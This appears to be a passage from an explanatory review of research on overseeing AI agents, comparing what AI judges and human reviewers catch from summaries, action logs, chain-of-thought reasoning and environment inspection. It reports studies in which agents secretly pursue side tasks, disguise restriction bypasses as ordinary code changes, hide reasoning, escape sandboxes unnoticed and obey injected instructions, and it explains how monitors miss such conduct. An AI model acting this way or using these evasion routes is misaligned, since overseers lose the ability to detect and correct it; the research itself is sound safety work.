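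Summarising doesn't always hide harm, and it may make a pattern easier to see. But every task was harmful, and Tian and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. The first monitor also had to judge each step during the run, while the summaries covered the whole pattern, so the improvement may come from seeing how the steps fit together rather than from the shorter text.

Evidence from people is also inconclusive. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when the display combined the agent's steps with summaries, but this doesn't show what they would have missed with summaries alone.

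A better test would plant known faults and keep the overseer the same while changing only the record it receives. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does this for AI-written research papers. A fixed auditor looks for false claims planted in the paper while the researchers vary the trace of the work. Comparing a summary with the complete log in the same way would show which faults the summary leaves out.

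## Does seeing the agent's own reasoning help the overseer?

An action log shows what an agent did but often not why. If an agent deletes a folder of test files, the log contains the same command whether the agent was clearing out old copies or removing tests that its code had failed. The reasoning the agent wrote just before the deletion may show which it was doing.

But an overseer who reads the agent's reasoning is relying on the agent's own account. The agent can be wrong about its work, like the web agent in *AgentRewardBench* that wrongly concluded its search filter had worked. It can also leave out what determined its answer and give a more respectable reason.

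An ideal judge would still never do worse with the reasoning than without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the uplift from an agent's reasoning, or "chain of thought", as

uplift = (best possible accuracy with the task and the reasoning) − (best possible accuracy with the task alone)

The uplift can't be negative, because a judge that made perfect use of its evidence would ignore the reasoning whenever it was uninformative. If reasoning makes a real judge less accurate, the judge has misread it or given it too much weight. The formula's baseline is a judge that sees only the task, so an overseer who already has the action log may gain much less from seeing the reasoning.

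### Catching an agent with a second task

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning improves an overseer's judgments over seeing the log alone. Agents worked on a main software task while secretly completing a side task. The judge received the main task and the transcript, but not the side task's instructions, and estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than the main task.

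The six main tasks ranged from looking up an Austrian election result on Wikipedia to finishing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks included counting the odd numbers in a short list and installing software with a known security hole. METR set each judge's threshold separately for each agent so that the judge flagged 5% of innocent episodes, which meant a judge couldn't catch more side tasks by flagging more episodes overall.

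The table shows the share of completed side tasks that judges caught, averaged over the judges:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

For GPT-5, seeing the reasoning reduced missed failures from 48% to 20%. METR first reported an improvement of more than 50 points and corrected it to 28 points in July 2026, so other sources may still cite the larger figure.

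The gain for Claude was only 6 points. METR had summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and these may have left out some of the clues. Judges also caught Claude more often without the reasoning, which may have left less room for improvement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the two agents' figures cover different sets of episodes. METR could collect visible reasoning on only some of the main tasks, so the episodes with and without reasoning may have differed too. The thresholds are noisy because about six innocent episodes out of 120 determine where a 5% threshold falls.

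The failures without reasoning suggest that seeing the reasoning helps when the actions alone don't reveal the agent's goal. GPT-5, as the judge, caught nearly every agent that ran a forbidden security tool, because the log contained the command. It tended to miss agents that could do most of the side task in their reasoning and then write a number or a few words in a notes file. In one episode, the side task was to copy a fixed phrase into a notes file. The agent wrote the phrase among its ordinary notes, checked that it was there, and then added it again. The judge saw all of this, but no statement that writing the phrase was a goal in itself, and put the probability of a second task at 0.03, below its threshold of 0.12.

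Reasoning also makes transcripts longer. Some were too long for the weaker judges to read, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to process 23% of its episodes, mostly ones that included reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight through reasoning as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the judge catches the harm. A weak judge can fail to do so even if the reasoning is full of evidence.

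### Reasoning, actions or both?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three views directly. One judge sees only the agent's reasoning, another sees only its actions and final answers, and a third sees everything the agent wrote. The judge is the same model each time, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has to answer one of three types of question:

- Did a planted change, such as a hint, influence the agent's answer?
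- Which steps did the agent take to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions?
- Does the agent's work have some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding test?

OpenAI scores each judge by multiplying its detection rate by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A judge that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A judge that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

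Judges that saw the agent's reasoning, with or without the rest of its work, did substantially better on average than judges that saw only its actions. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

The choice of questions partly explains this, because the first two types concern how the agent reached its answer, and reasoning is the closest thing to a record of that. In a multiple-choice task, the "actions" may be little more than the chosen letter. When OpenAI tested for deliberate sabotage in a realistic codebase, however, judges with access to actions did significantly better than judges with only the reasoning.

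### How can anyone know what influenced an answer?

Scoring the question about hints is difficult because an agent that answers correctly after a hint might have got there without it. Experimenters can only measure the hint's effect over many attempts. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, show how this works with small open models. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt includes the correct answer as the user's guess. They run each question several times with and without the guess, then calculate

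minimum share due to the hint = (success rate with hint − success rate without hint) / success rate with hint

monitorability score = (share of correct answers with the hint that the judge attributes to it) / (minimum share due to the hint), capped at 1

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. Then at least half of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the judge finds an admission in 30% of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

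The score measures how much the reasoning reveals to a careful judge, but unlike OpenAI's score, it doesn't count false alarms. This is a serious gap, because a judge that attributed every answer to the hint would score a perfect 1.

### Innocent and guilty-looking reasoning

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two qualities of a model's reasoning that are easy to confuse with honesty. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning can have both qualities without being what researchers call faithful, which means reflecting how the model actually reached the answer.

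On some of OpenAI's health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. The argument was easy to follow and led to the answer, so the judge had little reason to suspect outside influence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

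Wording can have a similar effect. In coding tasks that tempted agents to get round a restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the restriction. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, and a judge that accepts such descriptions will miss the cheating. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment, and it attributes most of the gap between the two models at short lengths to where the judge set its threshold.

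Reasoning can also make correct work look bad. On the same coding tasks, the judge raised false alarms about Sol because Sol's reasoning mentioned shortcuts it had tried and then undone. A judge that saw the final code could have checked whether any shortcut remained. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that, across six reasoning models, judges often classed harmless reasoning as a problem. METR's false-alarm rate doesn't show these mistakes, because METR keeps the rate fixed by setting a higher threshold for judges that find more innocent reasoning suspicious.

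Whether the reasoning helps therefore depends heavily on what the overseer wants to know. It may contain the only direct evidence of whether an agent meant to cheat. But if the overseer wants to know whether a refund reached the customer's card, the reasoning can at most show that the agent believed it had paid, so the overseer needs the payment record.

The type of fault matters for a similar reason. An agent that deliberately ignores an instruction may write down that it is doing so, but one that misreads a minus sign doesn't know about the mistake and will confidently repeat it in its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning should help most with faults that the agent recognises and that leave few traces in the log. METR's results fit this, but METR doesn't report the gain from reasoning separately for each side task.

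The risk is smaller if the judge treats each claim in the reasoning as something to check. Two judges described earlier have such a rule. The Universal Verifier lets screenshots override the agent's claims, and the judge in *EVIDENT* may not count reasoning as evidence about a website. But a judge can only check a claim if it can see the relevant facts. In OpenAI's tests of whether agents got permission before acting, some agents relied on approval that the user gave in a later message. The judge that saw only the reasoning couldn't see that message, so it couldn't tell whether the action was authorised.

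None of these experiments varied both access to the reasoning and the instruction to verify it, so it is unclear how much a better instruction would reduce the harm from misleading reasoning.

### Is the reasoning becoming less informative?

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well an overseer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is behaving as it should. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the monitorability that comes from a system's reasoning might depend on current training methods, and so might not last.

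OpenAI's tests suggest that seeing the agent's reasoning already helps overseers less than it did. Judges that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, the gap mostly closed, but it remained on destructive actions and on the health questions where Astra gave an argument that looked independent.

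Judges that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra, while judges that saw only its actions did better. Part of the improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the planted influence. But another part came from a task where both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor only because it hid them less skilfully.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps gives an overseer less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One of its tests used mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems without written working that would take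 such a student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks, including puzzles, to estimate the length of task that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. An earlier forecast based on the same tasks had a median of just over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

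An agent's reasoning can still help an overseer. OpenAI found that when a task required written reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. The overseer should therefore still find evidence in the reasoning on such tasks, but fewer tasks require it as models manage longer problems without writing.

Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an extra instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the correct answer.

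A model that can follow such instructions won't necessarily disguise its reasoning unprompted. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Its tests didn't measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied where these two abilities come from. They found that models reason better without writing when the underlying model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. A model can gain more control over its written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards, or through training on text that other models wrote. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through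 their reasoning as developers scale them up.

That forecast is plausible, but it rests on two proxies that Wang, Low and colleagues themselves call imperfect, and neither measures how often an overseer is wrong. The effect of training is also unsettled. OpenAI found in March 2026 that control fell quickly as models received more training after the initial stage, so the effect may depend on what that training consists of.

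Another suggested cause is a looped architecture, which passes each piece of text through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. Outsiders have speculated that Astra uses one. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang doubled the number of loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and told it not to mention the hint. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. Looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

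An agent's action log may not make up for less informative reasoning. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a judge watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out ended in an escape that raised no alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate may have risen because more attempts succeeded, because the judge missed more escapes, or both.

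## Does it help when the judge can look things up for itself?

Tools can give a judge two different kinds of access. Some let it browse a recording of the episode and open any screenshot or log entry, while others let it query the environment the agent left behind, for example by reading a file or searching a database. Suppose an agent clicks "Save" and reports that the spreadsheet is up to date. The judge can find the click in the recording, and perhaps an error message just after it, but it needs access to the environment to open the spreadsheet and check the report directly.

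### Browsing a long recording

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues tested browsing on 1,373 desktop items. The failures among them are the recordings with swapped instructions described earlier. In one, the user wants a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as instructed. The final screenshot is rarely enough to judge such cases. A judge given only that screenshot and the instruction had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

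The direct judges received every action and a small screenshot of each step. The judges with tools could open the action log and any screenshot in a folder that held the recording. The table shows results for six models on the 528 hardest items.

| Model | Direct: missed failures | Direct: false alarms | Direct: balanced accuracy | Tools: missed failures | Tools: false alarms | Tools: balanced accuracy |
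|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 44% | 68.6% | 10% | 28% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 77.4% | 10% | 34% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 14% | 66.5% | 29% | 33% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 39% | 6% | 77.6% | 35% | 25% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56% | 5% | 69.5% | 48% | 23% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 37% | 60.1% | 68% | 38% | 46.8% |

With the tools, GPT-5.5 gained 12 points and Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7. Five of the six models missed fewer failures with tools, but only GPT-5.5 also raised fewer false alarms. Qwen 3.6 27B raised four times as many false alarms, which outweighed the few extra failures it caught.

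Free access can hurt because the judge has to find the evidence before it can weigh it. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged directly, it received all the screenshots, combined four to a picture. With tools, it opened six on average. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt asked for, while GPT-5.5 opened 12. But opening more screenshots isn't enough on its own, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and gained almost nothing.

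Operating the tools also takes skill, and the software around the model matters. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in one coding tool, Codex, and 51.2% in another, OpenHands. Lù and colleagues counted missing or malformed verdicts as errors, so a low score may partly reflect failures to give a usable answer. They also warn that the direct and tool conditions differ in several ways at once. Image resolution is probably one of them. The direct judges saw each screenshot at 512 by 332 pixels or less, so GPT-5.5 may have improved with tools partly because it could read text that was illegible at that size.

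The way the researchers chose the hard items may exaggerate Qwen 3.6 27B's loss with tools. Three open models each judged every item eight times with tools, and the researchers classed an item as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. Items that open models misjudge with tools are therefore overrepresented in the hard set. On the 683 easier items, Qwen lost only 2.4 points with tools, while GPT-5.5 still gained 8.2.

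Another test suggests that browsing helps mainly on difficult episodes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can work from a recording or a live machine. Using recordings and running on Gemini 3 Flash, the judge agreed with human labels on 87.2% of 1,019 episodes, compared with 87.0% for a single request to the same model. On the hardest 284 episodes, the judge agreed on 70.4% and the single request on 57.0%, though the judge's lead in balanced accuracy was only 3 points.

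### Opening the work itself

The idea of a judge that inspects the finished work comes largely from *Agent-as-a-Judge*, in which Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI-development tasks. The tasks had 365 requirements, such as saving generated images in a particular folder. Three experts each judged every requirement independently, then debated until they agreed. The judge with tools mapped the project's files, found and read the ones each requirement referred to, and gave its verdict.

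For an agent called OpenHands, the judge with tools agreed with the experts on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for a direct judge. The experts considered 43% of the requirements met. The judge with tools also accepted 43%, but the direct judge accepted only 11%, so most of its errors were rejections of finished work. Giving the direct judge the agent's log as well raised its agreement to 71%.

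Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's components one at a time. Without tools for exploring files, the judge agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% when the judge could also read files, and 90% when it could also find the relevant file. A memory of its earlier verdicts made the judge worse because one mistake led to others, and a planner made it worse by making its procedure unstable.

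*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 516 episodes of web research and work with files, databases and office documents. The same models judged with and without tools for searching the web or inspecting the final environment. Their score, F1, combines precision and recall for successes. Tools raised it from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With tools, DeepSeek narrowly beat the best judge without them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.

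Tools reduced DeepSeek's false alarms in all seven kinds of task, for instance from 30% to 9% on file tasks, but they didn't always help it catch failures. It accepted about half of the failed file tasks with or without tools. On web research that required several linked searches, it accepted 36% of failures with tools and 21% without them.

A judge can have the right evidence and still misunderstand it. About 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks came from misreading what a tool returned, and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found the seven remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction. It still accepted the agent's work because it found the agent's reading "defensible".

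*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a safeguard against some of these mistakes. The judge must cite a source for each claim, and a program retrieves the cited content again. If the judge claims that a stored savings goal is $20,000, the program compares that figure with the stored value. A separate model, shown only the claim and the cited content, checks claims that need interpretation. This should catch misread values, but probably not a judge that describes a violation correctly and then excuses it.

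Tools can also hide evidence from a judge. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at the AI data company Scale AI that read a financial memo through software that extracted the text but dropped the charts. The judge marked the requirements about the charts as met, while noting that it couldn't verify them.

### Probing the machine after the episode

On a live machine, VeriCUA works in four steps:

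1. It looks around to learn which apps are installed and where they store their data.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, using what it found to interpret them.
3. It checks the requirements by reading the screen, files or databases, and chooses each check according to what is still unsettled.
4. It applies fixed rules to the findings. The agent's own claims can't prove anything. One lasting record, such as a file, can confirm a requirement, but rejecting one takes two separate checks. If the evidence doesn't settle the task, the judge gives no verdict.

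Sun and colleagues compared it with a direct judge and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. In the table, an episode without a verdict counts as rejected.

| Benchmark | Direct judge: missed failures | Direct judge: false alarms | Script: missed failures | Script: false alarms | VeriCUA: missed failures | VeriCUA: false alarms | VeriCUA: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
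| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15% | 30% | 17% | 15% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 28% | 25% | 26% | 22% | 14% | 29% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 25% | 40% | 22% | 28% | 5% | 40% | 30% |

VeriCUA missed far fewer failures than either the direct judge or the script. The comparison with the direct judge favors VeriCUA, because that judge saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. The script is a fairer comparison because it had full access to the phone or computer. But the model that wrote the script hadn't explored the machine first, so the script could look for data in the wrong place.

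VeriCUA was cautious and often gave no verdict on successful work, so its false alarm rate on OSWorld and ScienceBoard was no better than the direct judge's. But it may have missed fewer failures than reported, since Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 misses counted on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's own checker.

Access to stored data mainly helped the judge reach a verdict more often. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict in 45% of episodes when it could look only at the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It missed three failures in both conditions. In one episode, the agent had to fill a playing queue, a task that couldn't be confirmed from screenshots alone in the phone study described earlier. VeriCUA found the songs in the player's database, in the right order. In another, the agent claimed to have recorded the one video the user wanted,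 but the phone's media records listed three clips.

### Which harms does each source reveal?

An agent can complete its task and still do harm. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested whether a judge finds more harm by reading the agent's log or by inspecting its environment. Both judges used the same model and definitions of harm. One, here called the log judge, received the instruction, the agent's actions and its final message. The other, the state judge, had tools for inspecting the environment but no log.

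| Environment | Real harms | Log judge caught | State judge caught | At least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| Desktop | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| All | 127 | 60% | 78% | 86% |

The log judge did especially badly in the browser, probably because it is harder to tell what an action does from a logged click than from a typed command. In one browser episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The log showed that the agent had saved a card, but not that the new card had replaced the user's own.

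Ten harms were visible only to the log judge. Eight were desktop episodes in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. In three of those eight, the agent obeyed instructions hidden in material it was reading, which is called prompt injection.

The state judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless desktop episodes, while the log judge flagged 6. Combining the two, so that an episode counted as flagged if either judge flagged it, produced 15 false alarms. In the browser, neither judge flagged any of the 53 harmless episodes, but the state judge reached no verdict on 26, often because it got stuck repeating the same query.

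The two judges differed in more than the evidence they were given. The log judge answered in one request, while the state judge could investigate over many steps, so some of the difference in their results may come from the extra steps. In the desktop test, the state judge also had no live machine to query. It inspected recorded screens and the files as they were before the episode, which is closer to browsing a recording without the agent's own account. The log judge received a caption of the final screen in that test. The file and browser tests are therefore better evidence about querying an environment, but the state judge reached a verdict on few of their harmless episodes.

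### Would one judge with both sources do better?

Setia and colleagues also gave the state judge the log. On the desktop episodes, adding the log cut the judge's average number of tool calls from 24.1 to 12.6, and the number that gathered evidence from 18.5 to 7.4. The researchers conclude that a judge with an account of what happened stops looking things up for itself. In one browser episode, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge, which also had the log, accepted the episode.

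The combined judge looked up less than the state judge but generally didn't catch fewer harms. The paper says that it missed more, but this was true only in the browser, by one episode. Across the 126 harms on which both gave a verdict, the combined judge caught 102 and the state judge 98. The log apparently made up for the evidence that the combined judge didn't gather.

Two separate judges still did better than the combined one. On the desktop, they caught 77% of harms between them, compared with 69% for the combined judge, and raised 15 false alarms instead of 14. Elsewhere they led by only one or two episodes. Part of the advantage may come from having two chances to notice a harm, but the researchers didn't run any judge twice to test this.

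Keeping the verdicts separate also shows where the judges disagree, and a company could send those cases to a person. The two judges agreed on 84% of desktop episodes, but 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong. Most of the errors were harms that both judges missed, so their agreement is weak evidence that an episode was harmless.

### When the log sounds reassuring

A log judge also reads text that the user or the agent wrote, and that text could make harm look legitimate. To test this, Setia and colleagues used two tasks in which an agent copied private files into another folder. They ran five versions of the prompt three times on each task. The harmful command and its result were the same in all 30 runs.

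Asking the agent for a more formal report made no clear difference. The log judge caught 3 of 6 harms when the agent had to give a one-line confirmation and 4 of 6 when it had to state that the operation had completed as specified. When the prompt also described the work as an authorised procedure run by a security engineer, the judge caught 1 of 6. The state judge caught all 30 harms across the five versions.

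With so few runs, the fall from 4 to 1 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The agent also added its own checking commands in some runs, so the logs differed in more than their framing. Still, the log judge's explanations in the file and browser tests are consistent with an effect of framing. It described the action as following instructions in 16 of the 31 harms it missed, but in only one of the 35 it caught.

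### When the environment changes, or doesn't

A judge that queries an environment sees its current state, which may differ from the state the agent left. Sun and colleagues therefore save a snapshot of the phone when the episode ends, and restoring it takes about 15 seconds. They also record the apps' stored data before the episode so the judge can tell new entries from old ones. Without such a record, a judge may blame the agent for something already there. In one of Setia and colleagues' file episodes, the state judge said suspicious network entries predated the agent's work, and the study's own check couldn't rule this out.

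The judge could also change the environment while inspecting it. VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of commands for reading data, and its software compares the stored data before and after the checks. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because this disturbs the screen.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the final state of file, database and office tasks by replaying the agent's actions. They left out tasks with unpredictable pop-ups or fast-changing information such as prices. So the results for judges with tools come mostly from environments that don't change on their own. None of these studies tested a system such as an order database that customers and staff keep editing, which would be harder to judge.

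Some harms leave nothing for a state judge to find. At Mohammadi's support desk, for example, the refund was right even though eligibility checks had been skipped. Other harms appear only after the state judge has looked, as in one of Setia and colleagues' episodes, where a keystroke recorder had not yet taken effect. In another episode, the agent deleted documents, and the state judge couldn't distinguish deleted files from files that had never existed. The log judge also missed that harm, although the log contained the deletion command, and only the combined judge caught it.

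### What does a verdict cost?

In *AgentHorizon*, a verdict from GPT-5.5 with tools cost about $0.40 and used around 514,000 input tokens. Verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.62 and $0.66 each. This is cheap compared with paying a human reviewer for the 15 minutes that each mismatched recording took, but the cost adds up if a company judges every episode.

Investigating an environment doesn't necessarily take more tokens than browsing a recording. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per phone episode, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. On recordings of web tasks, VeriCUA used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens, while three direct judges together used at most 61,000.

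Giving a judge tools may make it much slower but only slightly more expensive. Zhuge and colleagues' judge with tools took nearly two hours and cost $31 for the whole evaluation, while their direct judge took 11 minutes and cost $30. The human experts needed 86.5 hours.

The choice of model can affect a judge's cost more than the choice of evidence does. With GPT-4.1, Setia and colleagues' state judge cost $0.51 per desktop episode and the combined judge cost $0.27. With a cheaper DeepSeek model, they cost about $0.04 and $0.02.

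Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of test tasks, rather than continuously, and turning the harms it finds into scripted checks, which cost little to repeat. Scripted checks need testing too. Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI corrupted the most important number in the finished work for each of 38 tasks. None of those tasks' scripted checks failed the corrupted version, and 25 of them gave it a perfect score.

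## How well do people find an agent's errors, afterwards and while watching?

A person checking an agent's work can do most of what a judge with tools can, such as open screenshots, read the log and visit the same websites. People also know things they never told the agent, like which brand of toothpaste they prefer. But checking uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Some people review the result after the agent finishes, while others watch it work and step in when something looks wrong.

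### Reviewing a run with the ordinary display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. One side of the screen shows the trace, a running text containing the agent's plan, a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and saved screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

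In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or have the agent try again. One task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

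The agent's other assumptions were also easy to miss. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day. Only two realised that the agent had also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents could get different prices. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

In another task, a participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

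The first study measures how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result, not how often people missed errors. A participant could notice an error and fail to fix it, or not mind it. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes on a website, noticed that the sixth was missing and decided that five was "probably good enough".

### Which summary of the run worked best?

Most participants found the trace too long and repetitive. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays, each linked to annotated screenshots:

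- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text that justified the answer, with citations
- a list of the requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests

Participants saw a finished task with the agent's answer and one of these displays, and could still open the full trace. They had to say whether the answer was correct or whether there was too little information to tell.

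| Display | Wrong answers: judged correctly | Right answers: judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. But each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the list of requirements may have done best only because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot.

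Participants also took longest with that list and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may therefore have found some of the extra errors because they checked more, rather than because of the list itself.

### How a sensible plan hides a mistake

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people take a reasonable-looking process as proof of a correct result, and that displays that emphasise the process make this worse.

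But an agent can carry out a good plan badly. The right way to answer the aquarium question is to look up the ticket prices, add them up for four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. That plan is still sensible if the agent guesses the youth price, and a flowchart of the steps could look the same whether the agent guessed the price or looked it up.

Looking at the process can still help if the plan is faulty. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. Participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing the order of events, which is partly why they kept going from the list of requirements back to the trace.

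Supporting evidence could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the information they would have looked for themselves. Some of what the displays showed was the agent's own claim. The researchers made the displays by hand, following the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement, the display listed that requirement as met.

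### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the displays. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

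Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgments. The paper doesn't list the number of errors of each kind, but its averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| False alarms | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
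| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display helped people reject wrong answers faster, but not more often. Their accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. The researchers suspect the rows of green ticks contributed to this.

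But a study of twelve people can't establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from about half a standard deviation worse to nearly a full one better, so the new display could make people less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations), and that result comes from 11 judgments per display in one of several subgroups that the researchers examined. Many participants also did the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The rise in confidence is a good reason to test for overconfidence in a larger study, but this study doesn't show how large the effect is or whether other displays cause it.

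### Do explanations generally make people too confident?

Studies of AI advice give some support to the idea. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers told participants that an AI lacked a crucial piece of information. Even so, participants' final decisions agreed with the AI's advice 81% to 82% of the time when they saw its reasoning, compared with 77% when they didn't. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning.

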